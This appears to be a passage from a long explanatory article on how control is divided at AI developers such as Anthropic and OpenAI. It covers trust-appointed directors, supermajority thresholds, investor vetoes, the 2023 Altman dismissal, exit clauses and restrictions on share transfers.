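Anthropic announced in April 2026, when Novartis chief executive Narasimhan joined the board, that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. That majority depends on counting Liddell, a former White House official, as a Trust appointee. Anthropic's announcement of his appointment did not mention the Trust, so loops had to infer by elimination that he held one of its seats. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the Trust really elects a majority.

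The Trust's appointees held a majority on the board for about a month. Kreps's resignation then turned their 4–3 majority into a 3–3 split, and the Trust had still not replaced him in early October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Accounts of the later prospectus, such as NDTV Profit's, describe the Trust's directors as a majority of the "authorised" seats, a count that includes vacant seats.

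Anthropic has not explained the delay. The trustees may have been careful, and they could have made an appointment at any point if something had alarmed them. But a search for a suitable director takes months, which is too slow in an emergency. The Trust also had only three trustees when it filled its fourth seat, and one of them had served for less than three months. The Trust's control therefore depends on how many directors are in office and how many trustees are available to choose replacements, as well as on how many seats it is entitled to fill.

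### The OpenAI Foundation and the people who sit on two boards

The Foundation's right is wider because it covers every seat. OpenAI set out the terms in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) when it reorganised in October 2025. As long as the Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock (unrelated to Anthropic's Class N), its board has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs the business. The Foundation's board can also remove them, though the memorandum does not describe this power as "sole". Someone else might therefore share it, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the stock.

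The overlap between the two boards weakens this arrangement. When the reorganisation took effect, every Foundation director also sat on the board of OpenAI Group except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee. The directors responsible for supervising OpenAI Group would therefore mostly have been supervising themselves, and they would have had to act as Foundation directors to remove one another from OpenAI Group's board.

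Sharing directors creates less of a conflict on safety and security, because OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission there. The conflict is greater over money. For example, OpenAI Group has promised to give the Foundation, free of charge, any staff time, research access and models that it reasonably needs. A director of both would represent both the organisation requesting these resources and the one providing them. If the two organisations disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

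OpenAI made several promises in response to this problem. The chair of the safety committee, currently Kolter, must stay off OpenAI Group's board but can attend all its meetings and see the same papers as its directors. At least one more of the Foundation's existing directors was to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. People who sit on both boards must take yearly training, given by OpenAI Group's compliance chief and outside lawyers, on their two sets of duties.

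Having two directors who sit only on its own board would not make the Foundation independent. On a Foundation board of eight, the other six could sit on both boards and would win any vote in which they voted together. The two could ask difficult questions and record their dissent, but it would take at least five such directors to outvote the rest. There is a case for some overlap, since people who sit on both boards know what is going on in the company, and two boards hostile to each other could paralyse it. At Anthropic, by contrast, none of the trustees is a director, so they are better placed to judge the board from outside but depend on others to tell them what happens there.

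### Heavier votes and advisory seats

All of this assumes that each director has one vote, but Delaware law allows a charter to give some directors more. Press reports in 2025 described such an arrangement at Thinking Machines Lab, the startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati's board vote reportedly outweighs those of all the other directors combined. If four other directors had one vote each, she would have at least five, so investors who filled all four seats still could not outvote her.

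Removing Murati to get around this would also be difficult. The founding team's shares reportedly carry a hundred times as many votes as ordinary shares, and the team has let her vote them. This gives her more formal power than any single person has at Anthropic or OpenAI, but it did not stop two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, from returning to OpenAI in January 2026.

A strategic investor may accept an advisory seat with no decision-making power. In September 2025, ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral for a stake of about 11%. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, joined Mistral's strategic committee, which ASML described as having an advisory role in Mistral's strategy and technology decisions. He can hear about plans early and argue against them, which may be most of what ASML needs as a supplier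 that also wants to use Mistral's models in its own products. Unlike the Trust or the Foundation, ASML cannot use its seat to change who runs the company.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman remains the best test of how much power control over a board gives. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and controlled the business. At the start of 2023 there were nine directors, so a dismissal would have needed five votes. Three then left and the others did not replace them, so a dismissal needed only four.

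In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director when Altman was dismissed, said he had considered proposing the removal for at least a year. He said he had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. He also wrote a memo of about 50 pages accusing Altman of persistent lying, and gave it only to the independent directors because he feared what Altman would do if he found out. On November 17, Sutskever and three other directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, voted to dismiss Altman. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day.

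The directors were able to hold the vote because they kept it secret, but the secrecy left them without allies afterwards. They told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision shortly before the announcement. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, was soon trying to bring Altman back, and on Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch.

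Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft, and the company indicated that their colleagues could join too. An employee who resigned alone in protest would have lost a salary and changed very little, but with jobs waiting for everyone, almost the whole staff could threaten to leave together at little risk. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive a mass departure. By Monday even Sutskever had signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

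Microsoft's own position was also strong because it supplied the computers that OpenAI depended on, had not yet paid all the money it had promised, and had a licence to use OpenAI's technology. If the staff moved, Microsoft could carry on much of the work itself. The venture investors had less leverage, but they could refuse to buy the employees' shares or to invest more.

The directors still had the legal right to refuse for as long as they liked, but to use it they needed a company that could function without Altman. According to Sutskever's testimony, they spent part of that weekend discussing a merger with Anthropic, under which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He opposed the idea, and the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner has disputed parts of his account. The merger would have given the directors a replacement for Altman and for some of the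 departing researchers. Without it, they could have kept control of OpenAI, but with few employees left.

Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back. Of the four who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. The directors still had some bargaining power, because Altman needed them to appoint their successors and no one else could. The new board started with D'Angelo and two outsiders, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. Altman did not get a seat until March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had investigated his dismissal. The firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required it to dismiss him. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without warning the people who mattered most to the company.

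Critics usually say that such boards do too little because they need investors' money and the staff's goodwill. Fried and Reiter think the boards can also do too much. They compare OpenAI with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence. The next year Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. Fried and Reiter argue that in both cases the directors harmed investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. Two cases are limited evidence, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.

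The comparison is still useful because each board had an undisputed right to make a decision but didn't control what it needed to make the decision last. Ben & Jerry's parent company had power over operations and finance, and OpenAI's board didn't control the staff, computers and money it needed. OpenAI's directors might have done better if they had prepared a successor and explained their reasons to senior staff and Microsoft beforehand. But each conversation would have increased the chance that Altman would hear of the plan and organise against it.

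Anthropic's general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, told worried customers and investors that a dismissal like Altman's at OpenAI could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that it could. Israel was right that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive overnight, since it has to act through the board. But four directors could still do it, and they would then face similar pressure from staff and investors to that faced by OpenAI's board. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders and employees together also have enough votes to overrule the Trust, an option that Altman's supporters lacked.

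## Vetoes and supermajority thresholds

The security of Anthropic's Trust depends on what share of votes can overrule it and whose votes count. High thresholds work much like vetoes. If a decision needs 85% of the votes, a holder with more than 15% can block it, even without a contractual veto.

A veto is weaker than the power to direct a company because it can only preserve the status quo. An investor with a veto over borrowing can stop a company from taking a loan, but it can't choose the lender or make unwilling directors borrow. The harm a refusal does depends on what happens without an agreement. A company can carry on as before if holders block a merger, but if they block a budget it may have to run on last year's figures, which would quickly cause trouble for an AI developer with fast-rising computing costs. A veto holder can also trade its consent, for example by approving a new share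 issue in return for a board seat.

### What venture investors can usually block

The National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for American venture firms, publishes model documents that many startups use as a starting point. Its model charter includes a list of protective provisions. The company needs consent from an agreed share of the preferred stock before it takes steps like these:

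| Step that needs consent | What the veto protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, merging or closing the company | The investors' payout | The company can still turn down every offer |
| Changing the charter to the preferred holders' disadvantage | The rights they paid for | Changes of strategy, which need no new charter |
| Creating shares that rank equal to or above theirs | Their place in the queue for money | Lower-ranking shares, which can still dilute their votes |
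| Paying dividends or buying back shares | The company's cash | Spending the same cash on salaries or computers |
| Borrowing above an agreed amount | Their claim on assets, which comes after lenders' | Large contracts that do not count as debt |
| Changing the number of directors | The weight of their board seats | Who fills the other seats |

A veto over borrowing can miss very large commitments, because it would not stop a company from signing a cloud computing contract unless the definition of debt covered it. According to reporting that thezvi quotes, Anthropic has to pay around $450 billion under such contracts over the next seven to ten years, and most of them cannot be cancelled.

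The association's model investors' rights agreement goes further by listing decisions that the board can take only if the investors' own director agrees. These decisions typically include hiring and dismissing executives, making deals with insiders, entering a new line of business, and selling or licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. At an AI company, that last item could cover giving a partner a copy of the trained model. These vetoes bring investors closer to running the company, and the European Commission treats a veto over senior appointments as a sign of joint control. But a director must use these vetoes in the company's interest, while a shareholder can usually refuse consent for selfish reasons.

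Anthropic used to have a rule of this kind. Earlier versions of its charter, loops found, required approval from either 61% of the directors or the director chosen by the preferred shareholders for matters listed in an unpublished agreement. Three directors on a board of five make up only 60%, so if the investors' director refused, all four others had to approve. The rule was no longer in the charter by September 2026. The investors' director could still withhold approval from certain share issues, such as new employee option plans, but this only triggered terms protecting investors against dilution, which made the share issues more expensive without blocking them.

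### How a small holder keeps or loses a veto

A startup usually creates a new series of preferred stock each time it raises money. Suppose a company has 10 million Series A shares, 20 million Series B and 70 million Series C, and an early investor owns 6 million of the Series A. If a merger needs a majority of each series, this investor can block it with 6% of the preferred stock. If the charter pools the three series into one vote, a merger needs the votes of just over 50 million of the 100 million shares. The Series C holders can provide those votes on their own, so the early investor can no longer block the merger alone.

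A small shareholder can lose its veto without selling any shares. Later investors often ask for a pooled vote, in which all series vote together, because they don't want to buy the consent of someone who invested a small sum years ago. Even if the series were pooled from the start, each large funding round reduces the earlier holders' share of the vote. An early investor who expects this can ask for a separate series vote on the few decisions it cares about most.

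Delaware law automatically gives a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights. But a company can sometimes get the same result through a merger, which does not trigger this protection. In 2002 the venture firm Benchmark tried to stop Juniper Financial, a credit card company, from using a merger to push Benchmark's preferred shares down the order of payment. The Delaware Court of Chancery refused to intervene because Benchmark's veto did not clearly cover changes made by merger. The vetoes in the model documents now expressly cover such changes.

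If one shareholder holds an entire class of shares, that class gives the holder a veto that sales of ordinary shares cannot dilute. The OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of OpenAI Group's equity after the reorganisation of October 2025, which was too little to block an ordinary majority vote. Under the memorandum with California's attorney general, however, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for certain major steps, whatever percentage the Foundation owns.

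The right of approval adds to the Foundation's power to choose every director, because replacing directors works only while their decision can be reversed. If they sold the company's main business, the Foundation could dismiss them the next day but not get the business back. The right of approval lets it refuse before the sale. Because the approval has to be in writing, OpenAI Group also can't treat the Foundation's silence as consent.

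An approval right lets the Foundation block a step but not initiate one. On steps that do not need its approval, the Foundation has to act through the directors it appoints. The overlap between the two boards also weakens the approvals, because most of the people deciding whether to approve a step may already have voted for it as directors of OpenAI Group.

### The thresholds in Anthropic's 2024 charter

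OpenAI's investors cannot vote away the Foundation's powers, but Anthropic's stockholders can, at least on paper, vote away those of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a "failsafe" that lets sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it does not give the thresholds. In June 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*).

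The charter allowed stockholders to approve a change to the Trust's powers either by winning separate votes in three groups or by winning a very large majority of all voting shares counted together.

| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate votes, all three required** | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
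| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Or one combined vote** | | |
| All voting shares | At least 75% | At least 85% |

The separate votes protected a small group of early supporters. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, the Series A, in 2021. The investors included Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI safety. By 2024 the $124 million was a tiny part of the money the company had raised, but the Series A holders still had a separate vote. The combined vote removed this protection, because holders of a large enough majority of all the shares could outvote both the Series A holders and the founders.

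The Trust gained the right to choose a majority of the board on the "Final Phase-In Date", and the thresholds rose one year later. The Final Phase-In Date was to be the earlier of May 24, 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. It fell in November 2024, which suggests that the board determined this around March of that year.

Neither method counted the Trust's own Class T stock or preferred stock without votes. Amazon and Google, which had invested through notes that could convert into non-voting shares, therefore could not use those investments to help vote the Trust down. But excluding non-voting shares also makes a high threshold less demanding than it looks. If 30% of a company's equity has no vote, an 85% threshold applies only to the other 70%, so the owners of 59.5% of the equity could pass a change.

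Non-voting equity also reduces the stake needed to block a vote. A holder needs more than 15% of the voting shares to stop an 85% vote. If 30% of the equity has no votes, that is more than 10.5% of all equity. With a 75% threshold, it would be more than 17.5%. In general, if *t* is the threshold and *n* is the fraction of equity without votes, a blocking stake has to be larger than (1 − *t*)(1 − *n*) of all equity.

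Changing the Trust's rights in the charter required the approval of at least 75% of the board as well as the stockholder vote. On a full board of five, that meant four directors, including at least two of the Trust's three appointees once it had filled its seats. On today's board of seven, the same rule would require six directors, including at least three of the Trust's four. The trustees could also replace an appointee who seemed likely to vote against them, if they acted in time. The charter set the same requirements for changing its amendment rules, so opponents of the Trust could not simply lower the thresholds first.

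Vacant board seats could have removed much of this protection. From Jay Kreps's appointment in May 2024 until Reed Hastings's a year later, Kreps was the only Trust appointee among Anthropic's four directors. If the rule counted only directors in office, the other three were exactly 75%, enough to approve a change without Kreps, but if it counted all five seats, they would have needed his vote.

The requirement for board approval is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the failsafe as a way for stockholders to act without the trustees. Stein-Perlman called the description "odd and misleading" if it referred to the charter, but suggested that it might refer to the unpublished trust agreement instead. In October 2026 loops reached a similar conclusion about the charter as amended that September, which contained no stockholder override. Even converting the Class T stock into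 ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes.

The charter sets out the powers of the Class T stockholder, and the trust agreement governs the trustees who decide how to use those powers. If stockholders can rewrite the trust agreement with a large majority, they may be able to change who the trustees are, or what they must do, without amending the charter.

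### Whether the founders' share counts

At the listing, Anthropic replaced the preferred stock that the 2024 thresholds relied on with new classes. Libnanews reports that, under the final prospectus, the Class T arrangements have their own amendment conditions, separate from the rules for general votes. Because of the founders' Class F share, it is especially important whose votes count toward those conditions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the share 50.1% of the vote on "matters submitted to stockholders generally", which may or may not include changes to the Trust. The charter could require a separate count that excludes Class F.

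The prospectus led thezvi to conclude that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This suggests that the founders' votes count in some form, but it does not establish that the 50.1% itself counts, so the table covers both possibilities. It assumes that the listed company kept a combined vote at one of the old thresholds, and that the founders own 22% of Class A and vote together.

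| | Class F and Class A count | Only Class A counts |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' share of the vote | About 61% | About 22% |
| Everyone else's share | About 39% | About 78% |
| Can others reach 75% alone? | No | Only if over 96% of their shares vote in favor |
| Can others reach 85% alone? | No | No |
| Outside support the founders need for 75% | Over a third | About 68% |
| Outside support the founders need for 85% | About 61% | About 81% |

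With these thresholds, hardly any change could pass if the founders all opposed it, whether or not Class F counts. The one exception, a 75% vote of Class A alone, is mostly theoretical. The 2024 charter measured its thresholds against all outstanding voting shares, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. Many small investors in listed companies never vote, which puts 96% out of reach.

A split among the founders could change the result. If Class F counts and six remaining founders divide evenly, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as Class A. Public shareholders could then pass a change that three founders opposed. But those three would own almost 10% of Class A, so reaching 85% would require the votes of nearly all other shareholders.

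Whether Class F counts will matter much more later. If only Class A counts, any five founders can block an 85% vote today because they own about 16% of that class, while four own about 13% and cannot. But all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with less than 5% of Class A, too little to block a vote on their own. If Class F counts, their gifts would not change its voting weight. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the controlling share votes.

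Shareholders with a small part of the whole company could block a vote that requires 85% of Class A alone. A founder's roughly 240 million shares are 3.2% of Class A, which implies about 7.5 billion Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares of non-voting Class N stock, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. Class A would then be around 44% of the company, and the 15% of Class A needed to block a vote would be less than 7% of the company. This estimate is rough because the two percentages may treat options and unissued shares differently.

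Employees vote through their Class E stock on what Popular AI describes as "specified protections", and thezvi reports that their votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This weakens one motive for removing the Trust, since people who have pledged their shares gain less from a higher share price. But these employees still work for the founders, and they may want the charities they support to grow. If thezvi is right, control of the override has shifted somewhat from investors to company insiders.

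Reuters reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if the Class T stock passed from the Trust to someone not bound by the mission. Those provisions would be less secure than the Trust is now if ordinary votes could change them. Since 2020, Delaware law has let a company give up its PBC status with the approval of its board and a simple majority of the voting stock, unless its charter requires more. While Class F lasts, the founders can use their 50.1% to block such a move.

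### The dispute over the override

Stein-Perlman originally worried that the Trust might be powerless, because investors could remove its powers if it did anything they disliked. Investors might never have to do so, because trustees who expect to lose a vote may avoid the decision that would provoke it. Outsiders would then see only a quiet and cooperative Trust. He also worried about a clause that lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough, enforce the trust agreement, because stockholders might use it to take control of the Trust.

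He softened his view in comments on his own post. Someone independent told him that the enforcement clause was normal under Delaware law and applied only if the trustees broke the rules, though he had not verified this. He also tried to work out who held the voting shares, but could not finish from public information because some Series C shares carried votes and others did not. After that attempt, he tentatively described the thresholds as "super reasonable". He still asked Anthropic to announce major changes to the Trust promptly and to publish the trust agreement, or at least let a trusted outsider read it and report any serious concerns.

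Fried and Reiter defend the override as a protection against bad guardians. A company can reward managers for raising profits, but nobody has a comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so it can't give mission guardians incentives to pursue the mission well. An override lets someone outside the group stop guardians who are harming both investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter think Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI lacked such a check. Investors may also be more willing to accept guardians they can remove, and Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately choose guardians without an override.

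Fried and Reiter accept that the override makes the trustees more likely to do too little, which is close to what Stein-Perlman feared. The disagreement is mainly about whether it is worse for the Trust to give in to investors over a dangerous product or to wreck the company over a harmless one. Fried and Reiter add that restraint at one company may achieve little if less cautious competitors take the business it gives up. That argument applies to any safety measure a company adopts alone, so it gives no particular reason to prefer an override to better trustees.

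Anthropic's record so far gives little support to either side. Fried and Reiter suggest that the company may have avoided a crisis because its stockholders can remove the guardians. But the Trust's appointees first held a majority of the board in 2026. At Ben & Jerry's, the independent directors worked with Unilever for about two decades before their conflict became public, even though Unilever had no override. We would therefore expect Anthropic to go a few years without a crisis whether or not its stockholders could remove the guardians.

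The listing also weakens both arguments. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before the founders' share existed, and their case depends on investors being able to dismiss the guardians. If the thresholds are still close to the old ones, public investors cannot dismiss them over the founders' objections, which leaves investors with less protection against the Trust than Fried and Reiter supposed and also makes them less of a threat to it. The main threat to the trustees now comes from the founders, who run the company that the Trust is meant to oversee.

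### What high thresholds cost

A high threshold protects whatever is in the charter, including its mistakes. If the trustees stop taking the work seriously, or a badly drafted clause prevents them from replacing a director in an emergency, almost everyone might agree on the fix and still be unable to make it. Some American companies have asked their shareholders to remove old 80% voting rules and won nearly all the votes cast, but the proposals failed because too few shareholders voted.

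High thresholds also give small shareholders a reason to hold out. An investor with 16% can block a change under an 85% rule, so it can demand a payment or a commercial favor in return for supporting even a change it likes. Under a simple majority rule, the company could look for another investor's support instead. The problem is more serious when the company needs the change quickly, for example to close a funding round. A lower threshold makes it easier to correct mistakes, but also to remove a safeguard when it becomes expensive.

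Anthropic's 2024 charter dealt with this problem by setting a lower threshold from November 2024 to November 2025 and raising it to 85% afterwards. The Trust had at most two directors in office during that year, so the threshold rose before anyone had seen a board with a majority chosen by the Trust. This limited the year's value as a trial period, in which stockholders could have watched the Trust use its new power and corrected the design before it became harder to change.

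## Limits on selling shares, and how co-owners part

A blocking stake protects its holder only while the holder and its allies keep their shares. Companies and their investors therefore agree in advance on who may buy shares and how an owner can leave. These terms matter most at private companies and in joint ventures, which two or more companies set up and own together. They matter less at listed companies, because anyone can buy most listed shares on an exchange.

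### The usual exit clauses

| Clause | How it works | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to transfer | An owner needs approval, usually from the board, before selling | Remaining owners, against an unwelcome newcomer |
| Right of first refusal | An owner with an outside offer must first let the company or the other owners match it | Remaining owners |
| Tag-along (or co-sale) | When one owner sells, the others may sell to the same buyer on the same terms | Small holders, against being left with a new controller |
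| Drag-along | When a large enough majority accepts an offer for the company, the rest must sell too | The majority, against hold-outs |
| Lock-up | Owners promise not to sell for a fixed period | New investors or the other partners |
| Put option | An owner may make another owner buy its shares at an agreed price | An owner who wants to leave |
| Call option | An owner may make another owner sell at an agreed price | An owner who wants full ownership |
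| Buy-sell clause | One partner names a price, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price | Both partners, in theory |

A right of first refusal can discourage outsiders from bidding. A bidder may spend months studying a company, only for an existing owner to match the price and take the shares. If the insiders let the sale go ahead, the bidder has reason to worry that it offered too much.

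Tag-along rights make it harder for a large shareholder to sell its whole stake. Suppose A, B and C again own 40%, 35% and 25% of a company, and an outsider wants to buy A's stake. If C uses its tag-along right and B does not, A and C share the sale in proportion to their stakes. A sells about 25 percentage points and C about 15, so A still owns about 15% of the company. But if the drag-along threshold is 60%, A and C could accept an offer for the whole company and force B to sell at the same price.

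In a study of contracts at unlisted companies, Gomtsyan (2016) treats a tag-along right as an implicit put option with an outside buyer, and a drag-along right as an implicit call option on the other owners' shares.

### Why partners agree on these terms early

*An Analysis of Shareholder Agreements* (Chemla, Habib and Ljungqvist, 2007) uses a model to explain why partners often do better to agree on exit terms at the start than to bargain when someone wants to leave. The owners in the model invest early and can renegotiate later, after learning how they can help or harm each other. An owner who expects to lose in the later bargaining will invest too little at the start. Exit clauses prevent this by limiting what the other owners can take.

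In a hypothetical example, A and B each own half of a company, which will be worth $100 million if A first spends $40 million of its own money on it. A expects to end up with $50 million, so the investment makes sense. But B runs the company and could later divert $30 million to another business it owns, wasting a further $10 million. The company would then be worth $60 million. B would have $60 million, counting its half of the company and the diverted money, and A would have only $30 million.

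B doesn't need to carry out the threat. Both gain if A pays B to leave the money alone, because this avoids wasting $10 million. If they share that saving equally, A ends up with $35 million, less than the $40 million it invested. If A foresees this, it will refuse to invest.

A put option solves the problem. Suppose A has the right to sell its half to B for $50 million. If B diverts the money, A sells. B then has the $60 million company and the diverted $30 million, but has paid A $50 million, leaving it with $40 million. B would have had $50 million by behaving well, so the threat is no longer believable and A can safely invest.

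Chemla and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two other kinds of bargaining. One owner may have to pay another to make a later investment that would benefit the company, and one owner may hold out against a profitable sale or listing. If a buyer offers $150 million for a company worth $100 million to its current owners, someone with 10% gains $5 million but could demand much more to agree to the sale. A drag-along right removes that bargaining power. Their model also covers rights to start or join a public sale of shares, and "catch-up" clauses, which pay a departed owner extra if the buyer soon resells the shares for more.

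The argument for agreeing early is convincing, but it depends on a sensible price. If the company's value rises to $1 billion, a put on a half share at $50 million gives little protection, and a call at the same price would let one partner buy the other's half for a tenth of its value. The values of AI developers have changed this much within a few years. A formula or an independent valuation would be safer than a fixed price, though the partners may then argue about the valuation.

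### Deadlock and the richer partner

Two partners who each hold a veto may reach deadlock, in which they can't agree on a decision and neither will give way. Joint-venture contracts commonly send the dispute first to the partners' chief executives and then perhaps to a mediator. If that fails, a buy-sell clause, which lawyers also call a "shotgun" or "Texas shoot-out" clause, can end the partnership.

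The clause works like letting one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. Suppose R and P each own half of a venture worth $100 million, and R has to name a price at which P can either buy R's half or sell R its own. P can buy for less than a half is worth if R names less than $50 million, or sell for more than it is worth if R names more. R therefore does best to name $50 million, as long as P has enough money to buy.

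Now suppose P can raise only $30 million, and R knows it.

| Price R names | Result if P can pay | Result if P can raise only $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| $31 million | P buys and gains $19 million | P has to sell and loses $19 million |
| $40 million | P buys and gains $10 million | P has to sell and loses $10 million |
| $50 million | Neither gains | Neither gains |
| $60 million | P sells and gains $10 million | P sells and gains $10 million |

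R will name $31 million, just above what P can afford. P cannot protect itself by naming a price first. If it names $30 million, R buys P's half, which is worth $50 million, for $30 million. If it names more, R can choose to sell, and P will be unable to pay.

P might borrow against the shares, but a lender would have to be confident about their value, which is difficult with an AI developer. P would also need money for the venture's next round of computing costs. Contracts can help by giving the poorer partner several months to find a backer, or by setting a minimum price. Without such terms, a startup founder in a venture with a large cloud company would be in P's position.

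Differences in information cause trouble too. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (2010), by Richard Brooks, Claudia Landeo and Kathryn Spier, tries to explain why owners rarely use these clauses even though many contracts contain them. It uses a model in which one owner knows more than the other about the company's value. Naming a single price can reveal that knowledge or expose the owner to a bad trade, so owners prefer ordinary offers to buy or to sell, and sometimes fail to agree. The paper's laboratory experiments gave similar results.

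Partners who cannot agree may end up in court. In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two co-founders were deadlocked. One of them, Philip Shawe, bought the company in 2018, about four years after the dispute began.

### The sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic

An owner's bankruptcy can force an unplanned sale. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the people managing its bankruptcy had to raise money for its creditors. In early 2024, a court approved a sale of the stake, which was then about 7.8% of Anthropic, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

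In its *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), Clifton Bay Investments, the FTX affiliate that held the stake, agreed to sell about 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers at $30.0045 each, for roughly $884 million. A vehicle of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, took more than half of these shares for about $500 million, which is what FTX had paid for the whole stake. Haqshanas reports in *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings* that FTX later sold its remaining 15 million shares for over $450 million.

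American bankruptcy courts can sell property free of other people's claims on it, which could have helped the buyers escape Anthropic's restrictions, but the sale agreement kept the company's transfer limits in place. Each buyer also accepted Anthropic's existing shareholder agreements, including those on voting, first refusal and co-sale, as though it had been an original party. These agreements would otherwise have bound only their signatories.

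The paperwork for each sale included Anthropic's consent. CNBC reported in March 2024 that the company had ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. If so, Anthropic used its influence over the sale to decide which foreign governments could own part of it, even though the proceeds went to FTX's creditors.

The sale may not have transferred any voting rights. Dario Amodei has said in an interview that he saw enough warning signs about FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* confirms that the company had non-voting preferred stock. But the sale agreement calls the shares only Series B preferred and doesn't specify whether the new owners could vote them.

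If the shares had no votes before or after the sale, almost 8% of Anthropic was sold without affecting who controlled it. The precaution was sensible because voting shares would have given Bankman-Fried a say in the company, and the officials responsible for repaying FTX's creditors would then have chosen who got the votes.

### Sales that the companies refuse to recognise

Anthropic has since become stricter about who can own its shares. In a February notice, Anthropic (2026) warned that any transfer without its board's approval was void and that it would not recognise the buyer as a stockholder. It also barred special purpose vehicles (SPVs), companies that investors set up to hold shares on behalf of a group.

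Such limits are normal at private companies. Most startups require board approval for sales of common stock and often add a right of first refusal, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Practice varies more for preferred stock. Anthropic's notice drew attention because by May it named eight firms as unauthorised, including Forge and Hiive, two well-known marketplaces for private shares (Quartz, 2026). Both told Axios that they handled only transfers that the issuing company had approved.

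The notice named Forge and Hiive, yet vehicles run by both firms were among the 24 buyers in the 2024 FTX sale, whose paperwork provided for Anthropic's consent. Anthropic therefore seems to have tolerated SPVs when a bankrupt owner needed buyers. A later version of the notice named only one firm, Unicorns Exchange, but included a warning that removing a name did not mean approval. Buyers have to rely on the company's decisions about particular sales, which can change from year to year.

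OpenAI (2025) took a similar position in a July notice. Its shareholders need written consent to transfer shares, directly or indirectly, and even to use them as security for a loan. OpenAI also warned that it could invalidate the equity underlying unauthorised deals. That would hurt the original holder as well as the buyer, so it should deter employees who think they would lose nothing if a sale failed.

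Indirect deals are harder to detect because the company's register still shows the original holder. A shareholder can sign a forward contract, promising to deliver shares after the company lists, or sell an interest in an SPV that already owns some. The original holder may keep the votes after someone else has taken on the gains and losses, and then has little financial reason to vote carefully. A company that limits only registered transfers would miss these deals, which helps explain why both notices cover indirect interests.

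Companies also restrict share sales for reasons that have little to do with control. They may want to keep competitors from buying a stake and seeing confidential accounts. They may also want to stay below 2,000 registered holders, the point at which American law can require a private company to publish its finances. The restrictions also help the company sell new shares, because investors who cannot buy from employees have fewer alternatives.

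### When public trading begins

Listing lifts most of these restrictions, but usually not all at once. Investment banks ask insiders to sign lock-ups so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a schedule with more than twenty release dates. Under the version published before final pricing, employees and some other holders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day, and about 1.6 billion within 76 days.

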